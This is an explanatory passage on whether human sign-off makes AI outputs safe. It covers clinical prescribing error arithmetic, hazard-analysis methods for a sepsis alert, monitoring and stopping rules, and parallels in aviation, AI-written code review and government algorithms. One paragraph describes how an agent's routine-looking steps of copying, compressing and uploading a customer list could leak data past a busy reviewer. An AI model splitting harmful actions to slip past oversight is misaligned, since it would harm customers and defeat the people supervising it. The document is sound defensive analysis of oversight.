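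Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, argue that ISO 14971 concentrates on risks that lead directly to patient harm and doesn't fully cover problems like this. That is slightly harsh, since the standard also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, which can include trusting the software too much. But a manufacturer can't know whether a hospital will give its doctors 20 seconds or five minutes to check each draft, so the hospital has to assess that risk itself.

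### How many errors pass sign-off?

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past the doctor:

*Errors that pass sign-off = drafts × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)*

The table uses invented figures for 10,000 drafted prescriptions.

| Error rate | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
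| 0.5% | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 0% | 20 |

If a new version of an LLM halves the error rate, patients may gain nothing, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and doctors catch 60% of them, so 40 reach patients. If the new version makes 50 errors but doctors catch only 20%, 40 still reach patients. The new version helps only if the share of errors that doctors miss rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Once the error rate is below 0.4%, however, fewer than 40 errors reach patients even if doctors catch none.

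To know its own case, a hospital has to measure:

- how often the drafts are wrong, as judged by a pharmacist who has the full record but doesn't know what the doctor decided
- what share of the wrong drafts doctors catch at their normal pace
- how often doctors turn a correct draft into a wrong one (spoiling 0.2% of 9,950 correct drafts would add about 20 errors)
- how severe the remaining errors are, and how many of them pharmacists and nurses stop later
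- how many errors doctors made when they wrote the prescriptions themselves.

The hospital can't tell whether 40 errors is an improvement unless it knows how many errors the doctors made before they used the LLM. If they previously made 80 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, their prescribing would be safer with the LLM, even if they catch few of its mistakes.

The share of errors that doctors catch is the hardest to measure. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a pharmacist who reviews 1,000 drafts will find about five wrong ones. Five errors are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and are far too few to estimate the share caught.

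### Tracing the hazards of a sepsis alert

Analysts can use the formula to count errors, but not to find their causes. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for those causes in how people and machines direct one another. It builds on work by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who in the early 2000s proposed treating safety as a property of a whole system instead of its separate parts.

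Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to software that predicts sepsis in premature babies. A Dutch hospital was developing the software to alert physicians before they would otherwise suspect the infection. Physicians weren't yet using the software's output, so the analysis concerns planned use.

The analysis starts with the losses the hospital wants to avoid. The most serious is a baby's death or injury, and others include wasted time and breaches of privacy. Three hazards could lead to these losses when the software is in use: the physician misunderstands the output, gives antibiotics to a baby without sepsis, or diagnoses sepsis too late.

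The analysts then draw the control loop, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The software receives the baby's data and sends an alert to the physician, who may order a blood culture (a laboratory test for bacteria) or prescribe antibiotics. The test result and the baby's condition then inform the physician's next decision.

If the hospital requires physicians to use the alerts, Rismani and colleagues place the software above the physician in the diagram, because its output now limits what the physician can do. A false alarm that once prompted a second look might then lead directly to unnecessary treatment, even though the software is the same.

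Next, the analysts ask whether it would be unsafe to omit each action, do it wrongly or when it isn't needed, do it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Rismani and colleagues found 12 unsafe actions, which cover the following problems.

| Action | Missing | Wrong or unnecessary | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the physician | No alert although the risk is high | False alarm, or too many alerts | Alert comes late |
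| Physician orders a blood culture | No test for a baby who needs one | Test for a baby who doesn't | Test too early or too late |
| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | Sepsis goes untreated | Treatment based on a misread alert | Treatment too early or too late |

The analysts then trace the causes. A physician may leave a sick baby untreated because the software sent no alert and the physician assumed the baby was well. Another may ignore a correct alert after a week of false ones. Even a careful physician can make these errors by misjudging the baby's condition or the software's reliability.

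The final task is to turn the causes into requirements. Rismani and colleagues' guideline leaves this to the analyst, but for this alert the requirements might be:

| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The software has stopped receiving data, so it sends no alert | The screen shows "no current score" within five minutes |
| The physician treats silence as reassurance | A nurse's concern is enough to trigger an examination, whatever the score |
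| False alarms teach staff to ignore the software | The hospital reviews the alert threshold if false alarms exceed an agreed number per week |
| A blood culture result arrives after the physician has gone home | The laboratory sends it to a named physician on the current shift |

Only the first of these requirements would be met mainly by changing the software. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of their diagram for simplicity. This is a serious omission, because either may be the first on the ward to notice that a baby is unwell.

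Clinicians who do the work should therefore take part in the analysis. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, paired four physicists experienced in hazard analysis with a hospital team of mainly two physicists and two radiation therapists. The analysis also needs updating. The work in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* began before the hospital treated its first patient with the equipment and continued through the first year, drawing on lessons from real treatments.

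### Two other methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, a team takes each part of a system and lists how it could fail and what would happen as a result. The team often scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. In the sepsis example, a missed alert might score 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and a false alarm 3 × 9 × 2 = 54.

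The low score for false alarms could mislead the hospital. A single false alarm does little harm, but dozens make a physician more likely to ignore a real alarm. FMEA usually puts false alarms and ignored alarms on separate rows, so a team can easily overlook the connection.

Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts with how the work normally goes. Analysts record each activity's input, output, timing, resources, controls and preconditions, then ask how ordinary variation in one activity affects the others. On a busy night, a nurse may enter a baby's readings 40 minutes late, the laboratory may take an extra hour, and the physician may wait for both. Each delay is common and usually harmless, but together they could leave a baby with sepsis untreated for too long.

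| Method | Starts from | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A part that fails | Sensors, connections and other separate components | Can miss harm that occurs when every part works |
| STPA | A loss to prevent | Deciding who should do what before launch | Produces long lists without showing which problems are most likely |
| FRAM | Everyday work | Understanding how a ward really uses a tool | Takes a lot of observation and gives no simple ranking |

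A hospital could reasonably use STPA before launch, FMEA for the equipment, and FRAM once staff have settled into a routine. Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA for image-generating software and found STPA better at revealing hazards from how companies develop and use it. This finding fits the sepsis example, but the researchers were adapting STPA themselves and didn't test whether the analysis prevented any harm.

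### What a safety case contains

A safety case combines the hazards, requirements and evidence into an argument that an arrangement is safe enough for a stated use. Someone who doubts the conclusion can see which step to challenge.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, built part of such an argument for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. They used expert opinion and earlier research to identify four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each one.

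| Part of a safety case | What the study provides | What a pair would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and setting | The AI system makes fewer dangerous recommendations for intensive-care patients with sepsis | Who uses it, how much time they have and who can help |
| Hazards | Four cases of giving too much or too little treatment | Doctors following a wrong dose or rejecting a right one |
| Requirements | Avoid the four decisions | A maximum dose, and a rule for who takes over if the system fails |
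| Evidence | Comparison with past treatment records | Tests of doctors using the system, including when it is wrong |
| Doubts | No agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and missing information about patients | Changes in staffing, software and skill |

Clinicians made one of the four dangerous decisions 21,489 times (2.2%) in 984,269 data points from patient records. The original AI system recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained system did so 18,929 times (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians.

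This evidence about the AI system is useful but weaker than it looks. The counts come from the data that trained the system, so it might do worse with new patients. Some of the clinicians' "dangerous" decisions may also have been sensible. When blood pressure was very low, they gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time. They did this more often for patients who were less ill in other ways, so they may have deliberately tolerated the low reading in those patients.

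The study also doesn't show what would happen if doctors used the system. They might reject most of the 18,929 dangerous recommendations, or accept them and reject many good ones. Festor and colleagues rightly describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. To complete the argument, a hospital could have doctors treat simulated patients with the system, include some of its known errors among the recommendations, and compare the results with those of doctors working alone.

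### Which errors can sign-off handle?

Sign-off is a reasonable safeguard when errors have three properties:

- **Detectability:** the clinician can notice the error with the information and time available.
- **Correctability:** the clinician can put it right before it does harm.
- **Non-criticality:** an error that gets through does little damage.

| AI error | Detectable? | Correctable? | Non-critical? | Suitable safeguard |
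|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter gives the wrong room for a routine appointment | Yes | Yes, with a phone call | Yes | Sign-off |
| A summary omits a penicillin allergy | Only if the reader checks the full record | Yes, before the first dose | No | Automatic comparison with the allergy list |
| A pump gives too much insulin overnight | Only once glucose starts to fall | Partly, with sugar | No | A maximum dose the pump can't exceed |

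*AI Mismatches* (2025) recommends a similar assessment before anyone builds an AI tool. The assessment covers how severe the tool's errors would be, how easily people could detect them and how much effort it would take to mitigate them. Severe errors that are hard to detect call for a comprehensive plan, while mild and obvious ones may need no special measures.

It is easy to overestimate how well an AI system can be corrected when it makes a series of decisions about the same patient. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what happened after such systems made their first error and received a structured correction. The correction resolved 73.6% of the errors, but only 39.6% of cases ended in a safe recovery, which required a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem at the next two checkpoints. In 21.4% of cases, the system fixed the original error but a new potentially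 unsafe problem followed, so a clinician who corrects one step also needs to check the next few. Feedback worked only if it had clinical content, so merely telling a system to try again is unlikely to help much.

Better software could make errors easier to detect, but the evidence for this is limited. Hagiwara and colleagues suggest comparing several explanations of the same AI diagnosis and warning the clinician when they disagree. They tested the idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas, a type of skin cancer. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the investigators had classed anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. A warning based on that threshold would appear for nearly every image, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Their example of a suspicious case scored 0.363, well above the average. The study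 used an old image model and didn't test the warnings on clinicians.

### Safeguards that need less attention

US, European and World Health Organization recommendations all rely on clinicians to approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026). A *JAMA* commentary warns against depending on clinicians' vigilance (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, 2024). The table ranks six safeguards from least to most dependent on a clinician's attention to each case.

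| Safeguard | Example | What it needs from people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The software can't send a morphine order above a set dose | Setting the limit correctly | Blocks the rare patient who needs more, and lets smaller errors through |
| Independent check | A separate program compares each dose with the latest kidney test | Acting when the two disagree | May miss the same errors as the LLM |
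| Staged authority | The LLM drafts only repeat prescriptions until it passes a review | Careful review at each stage | Early results may not hold after an update |
| Review by sampling | A pharmacist rechecks 5% of signed prescriptions | Close attention to a few cases | The patient may already have taken the drug |
| Warning | A message says that two drugs interact | Attention whenever it appears | People dismiss frequent warnings |
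| Training | A course teaches common LLM errors | Remembering it in every case | Does nothing for a doctor who has no time to check |

ISO 14971 has a similar order of preference. It puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training.

Older prescribing software illustrates the difference between the top and the bottom of the table. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) cites a review that associated electronic ordering with about 54% fewer medication errors from illegible handwriting and transcription. Nobody has to watch for bad handwriting once prescriptions are typed. But clinicians override more than 90% of warnings about drug interactions. Many of these overrides are probably sensible, because many warnings don't matter for the patient concerned, but the habit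 of dismissing them makes it easier to dismiss an important one. Warnings can be improved, though. In one study the paper cites, tailoring kidney-related warnings to the patient's situation was associated with fewer inappropriate overrides.

Under the formula, training doctors and setting a hard limit can give very different results. If there are 50 wrong drafts and doctors catch 20% of them, 40 errors reach patients. Training that raises the share caught to 30% would reduce this to 35. A hard limit that stops 30 of the 50 drafts before doctors see them would reduce it to 16, if doctors still catch 20% of the rest. They may catch a smaller share, because the limit has removed the most obvious errors, but even at 10%, only 18 errors would reach patients.

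Hard limits on doses need exceptions because someone with severe cancer pain may need a morphine dose that would kill another patient. The hospital could let a pharmacist unlock the higher dose after calculating it independently. If staff start unlocking higher doses routinely, the limit works only as another warning.

### Monitoring after launch

A hospital has to keep measuring risk after launch, because software, patients and staff habits change. Override rates are easy to collect, but changes in them are hard to interpret. If doctors change 3% of drafts in January and 1% in June, the LLM may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading carefully.

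How often doctors agree with wrong outputs is more informative. A pharmacist reviews a random sample of drafts without knowing what the doctors decided, and the hospital then counts how many of the wrong drafts the doctors signed. Real errors are rare, so the hospital may also need to plant test cases. If doctors catch ten of 50 planted errors, they have caught 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%.

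However, planting errors can distort the result. If 10,000 drafts already contain 50 real errors, planting 50 more would roughly double the error rate, which may make the doctors more alert. Spreading the 50 planted errors over 40,000 drafts would raise the rate only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. The pharmacy system must also block every planted prescription, in case a doctor signs it.

Incident reports can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but somebody has to notice the error and connect it with the software. Alruwaili and colleagues cite evidence that safety reports often fail to identify electronic records as a cause. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* warns of "silent errors", omissions and inventions in AI-written records that clinicians and patients may both miss. A fall in reports may mean that staff have stopped finding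 errors, so the hospital should compare the reports with the results of its sampling.

#### What Duke-Margolis found

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, March 2026), found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI tools. It also reports that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks, and that it is often unclear who is accountable for a particular tool. Patients and families are usually among the first to detect harm, but they may not know that AI was involved. Software updates can also change the risks without staff realising.

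The white paper recommends that each hospital keep a searchable list of its AI tools, name the people responsible for each one, and set safety thresholds before launch. It also recommends planning how to pause a tool and what staff will do without it. Duke Health, its main example, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the tool join the investigation. The flag seems better than a separate reporting system, because a nurse who reports a wrong dose doesn't have to work out where to send the report. But it helps only if the nurse, or someone who reads the report, suspects that AI played a part.

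The findings come from an expert workshop and conversations with health systems and others, so they don't show how common each gap is. The paper also doesn't report whether Duke's system has reduced harm. Two of the paper's three authors work at the policy institute and the third runs Duke Health's AI governance programme, so an outside evaluation would be valuable.

#### When to stop

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will make the hospital pause the software. Without one, managers who have already paid for the software may find a reason to continue after each bad month. The rule should require an immediate pause after any error that could have killed someone, and a pause when less serious errors exceed a set limit.

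That limit is hard to set. Suppose the hospital signs 10,000 prescriptions a month, expects 40 to be wrong and rechecks a random 500. It should find about two errors. If it pauses the software whenever it finds six or more, chance alone will trigger a pause about once every 60 months. But if the true number of errors doubles to 80, the rule will take nearly five months on average to trigger, and by then almost 200 extra errors will have reached patients. If the hospital instead rechecks 2,000 prescriptions a month and pauses the software at 15 or more errors, the average delay falls to about a month and a half. At one minute per prescription, those checks would take a pharmacist about 33 hours a month.

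Pausing the LLM is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. If a hospital's doctors have not written a prescription without the LLM for two years, stopping it may also be dangerous. Staff therefore need to practise the plan for a pause regularly, as they would an evacuation plan.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Ahmed, Anni and Rony argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (August 2026) that failures in this kind of collaboration tend to set off others. Their taxonomy traces risks through four stages: dividing the tasks, working together, giving feedback and long-term adoption. It sorts the risks into six groups: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety or stress about AI.

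At the invented hospital, such a cascade might begin with a sensible safeguard. Managers worry that doctors sign too quickly, so they make the LLM explain every dose. Reading the explanations takes time, so the doctors begin to skim them. They catch fewer errors, get less practice at calculating doses and become more dependent on the LLM. A manager who measured only one of these problems would not see how they were connected. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that forcing people to think before they accept an answer adds to their workload and stress.

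The taxonomy is a useful list of side effects to check before adding a safeguard, but a weak basis for prediction. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the links are theoretical and that their strength and direction remain largely untested. Overload could make doctors accept the LLM's drafts without reading them, but it could equally make them dismiss its warnings, as they do with most alerts about drug interactions. The taxonomy allows for both outcomes, so a hospital can't use it to predict which to expect. Some individual links are also uncertain, since the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether using AI causes a loss of skill at all.

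A hospital could test one link at a time. It might introduce the explanations on a random half of its wards, then compare how long doctors in each group spend on each draft and how many planted errors they catch. If doctors with the explanations spend longer but catch no more errors than those on the other wards, the explanations are taking time that the hospital could use for a better safeguard.

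## When does human approval make AI safer in other high-stakes work?

Courts, police forces and software companies also ask people to approve AI outputs, for much the same reason as hospitals. The usual argument is that the system is safe because a qualified person checks each output before it takes effect. This argument depends on five premises about that person, and the clinical evidence only partly supports each one.

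| Premise | What the clinical evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The person can recognise an error | Orthopaedists usually settled their disagreements with an AI system correctly, but planted errors misled physicians with AI training |
| They have enough time and information | AI summaries often leave out something important, which a reader of the summary alone can't notice |
| Their errors are independent of the AI system's | An AI system that had received a physician's diagnoses often repeated them as its own analysis |
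| They stay alert when errors are rare | Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare |
| They have the authority to refuse | Clinicians usually do, but mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI system |

Small weaknesses add up. If each premise held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, approval would stop only about 59% of them.

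### A crew that had to take over

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand, and one of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying limits. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

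The copilots were qualified and had full authority over the aircraft, and the wrong speeds stayed on their displays for about a minute at most. But neither had practised flying by hand, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed, at high altitude. Their screens showed no clear message that the speed readings differed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning was designed to stop if the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalling.

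The BEA criticised the safety model as well as the crew's actions. Under that model, a crew was expected to steady the aircraft first, then diagnose the fault and choose the right procedure. The copilots were so surprised that they did neither, and without control of the aircraft they had little chance of working out what was wrong. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it counts sign-off and manual back-up as two safeguards when both depend on the same overloaded doctor. Before this accident, crews had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, but the industry's reporting systems had not revealed the pattern.

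One accident can't show how often crews fail, because investigators pay less attention to flights that land safely. The copilots were also taking over from automation rather than approving each of its outputs, so the case is stronger evidence about skill and information than about alertness. A later crash in Indonesia is more relevant to alertness. TimesLIVE (2022) reports that the pilots of a Sriwijaya Air jet apparently did not closely monitor a fault in the automatic throttle, and that investigators named complacency as a possible factor.

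### Who reviews AI-written code?

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged (added to the code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The company reached that goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

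| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of human-reviewed pull requests approved without a comment rose from about 56% to 69%. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, but those with twice as many changes to read probably read some of them less carefully.

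The company's usual measures showed little sign of this. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues reasonably treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have undone more changes if much of the new code had quickly broken.

But neither figure measures how many errors got through. The merge rate would be high if reviewers approved everything. A revert occurs only when someone notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it, so an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts grows. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, but 1.8 times as many pull requests. He and colleagues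 acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study therefore can't show whether the loss of human review made the software less safe.

The cause seems to have been a lack of time more than misplaced trust in AI. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five AI coding tools drew more comments on average than human-written ones, although they merged faster.

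Human review rates vary widely in software development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of projects. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so AI can't explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

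Automated reviewers could make up for some of the lost human attention, but they may miss the same faults as the models that wrote the code.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

Clinical studies test approval under fairly favourable conditions. Clinicians have licences, can examine the patient and often learn later whether they were right. A person who supervises AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, may have none of these advantages. An agent's speed alone can also make it impossible for one person to approve every action. If an agent takes 3,000 actions an hour and a person spends ten seconds on each, checking one hour of the agent's work takes more than eight hours.

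Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. An agent might copy a customer list, compress the file and upload it to an outside server. Each step could look routine to someone approving hundreds of unrelated actions, even though the steps together leak the customers' data.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. If a radiologist may have missed a cancer, a biopsy can settle the question. No comparable test exists for whether an agent found the fairest way to cut a budget, so an organisation can't measure what share of errors its reviewers catch in such decisions. It can still measure whether the reviewers agree with one another.

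Most of the clinical studies also concern accidental errors, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Someone who has tampered with an AI system will try to make its output look normal, so reviewers would probably catch fewer of these errors than of accidental ones.

Clinical results can't be used to predict how well human approval will work in other fields, because those fields have advantages that medicine lacks. Programmers, for example, can run new code through thousands of tests before anyone uses it, and can undo many changes within minutes. Research on other fields also has gaps. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments on people working with AI, many of them in games or general workplace tasks, and called for longer studies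 in real settings.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Many governments rely on human approval anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can overrule the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant evidence.

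Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. A person who approves everything may satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion can make decisions worse, as when US judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight rely on explanations, which can lead people to trust wrong outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

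Green's second objection is that these policies make it easier to adopt bad systems. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green adds that the promise of human oversight helps an agency justify buying such a system.

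Green proposes that an agency first justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. If officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without a person to correct it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means people can never oversee an algorithm well. In three of the seven clinical studies described earlier, clinicians working with an AI system did better than the system alone. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his evidence also predates LLMs. But these successes support his demand for evidence about each use, because a law can't assume every reviewer will do as well.

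Other researchers have responded by specifying what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument for four requirements: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The five premises don't include the last of these. A reviewer who can find and reject errors may still have little wish to do so if their bonus depends on how many changes the team merges. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds similar conditions in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, so the Act requires more than a reviewer's signature.

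Gaube and colleagues agree that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose spreading oversight across three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and change the system or the way staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism is aimed at the first layer and the two sides disagree less than their terms suggest.

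They still differ on what has to happen before launch, since Green wants both evidence and public approval. His proposal needs testing too, because a public review could also miss a bad algorithm. His stronger argument is that even perfect error-checking can't justify a system with an unjust purpose.

### Approving actions or approving the process

An organisation can approve each action an AI system takes, or approve limits on the system's actions and then check whether those limits work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent issues 2,000 refunds a day for a shop. Of these, 1,960 are small, averaging £40, and about 20 of them are wrong. The other 40 are large, averaging £1,000, and two of them are wrong. Without checks, the shop loses about £2,800 a day.

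| | Approve every refund | Approve the process |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | All 2,000, for 15 seconds each | All 40 large ones for 5 minutes each, and 100 random small ones for 3 minutes each |
| Daily checking time | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Errors stopped | 30% of all errors | 80% of the large ones |
| Remaining daily loss | About £1,960 | About £1,200 |

The advantage holds only if reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. The shop also accepts that nearly all the small errors will go through, but the random sample shows how common they are, which the 15-second checks might never reveal.

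The process needs four controls. A limit on authority requires a person to approve any refund above £100. Audits of a sample of refunds below that limit measure the agent's errors. An automatic stop pauses the agent if total refunds in an hour reach twice the normal amount, or if one customer receives several refunds, so that the agent can't split a large refund into small ones. Staged expansion starts the limit at £20 and raises it only after the audits show an acceptable error rate. After an update to the agent, the limit should come back down until new audits are complete.

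Several authors recommend a similar division. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue et al. (2026) note that tired people miss routine errors. They suggest that AI systems flag anomalies for people to judge and that people sign off on consequential decisions, with explicit thresholds for overriding the system when it flags anomalies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would require a person to be involved when a decision exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. He et al. advise software companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

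Approving the process is a poor substitute for approving each action when a single action can do serious and irreversible harm. Such actions need a hard limit, and a person needs to approve each one with enough time to check it properly.

An automatic stop is safe for refunds because customers can wait a day for their money. Where work can't pause, as on flight 447, someone has to be ready to take over.

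### What the premises add to the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework already recommends that organisations define and document human oversight, and the five premises would help them test whether that oversight works.

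| Function | Its general purpose | What the premises would add |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | Name who can refuse an output, protect them if refusal delays the work, and set a minimum time for each review |
| Map | Describe the use and its possible harms | For each type of action, record which errors a person could recognise, what information they would need and whether they see the AI output before forming a view |
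| Measure | Test and track the risks | Count the errors that reviewers catch at their normal pace and at the normal error rate, and how often they make the same errors as the AI system |
| Manage | Act on the results | Reduce the system's authority, add reviewers or change the process when a premise fails |

The software company that He and colleagues studied could test its reviewers with planted faults, as a hospital can test its doctors. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 faults when they had time but only 15 at their current workload, the company would have good reason to slow the changes or hire more reviewers. If they caught only 15 even with plenty of time, more reviewers would help much less, and the company would do better to add tests and tighten the limits on what the AI tools can change.
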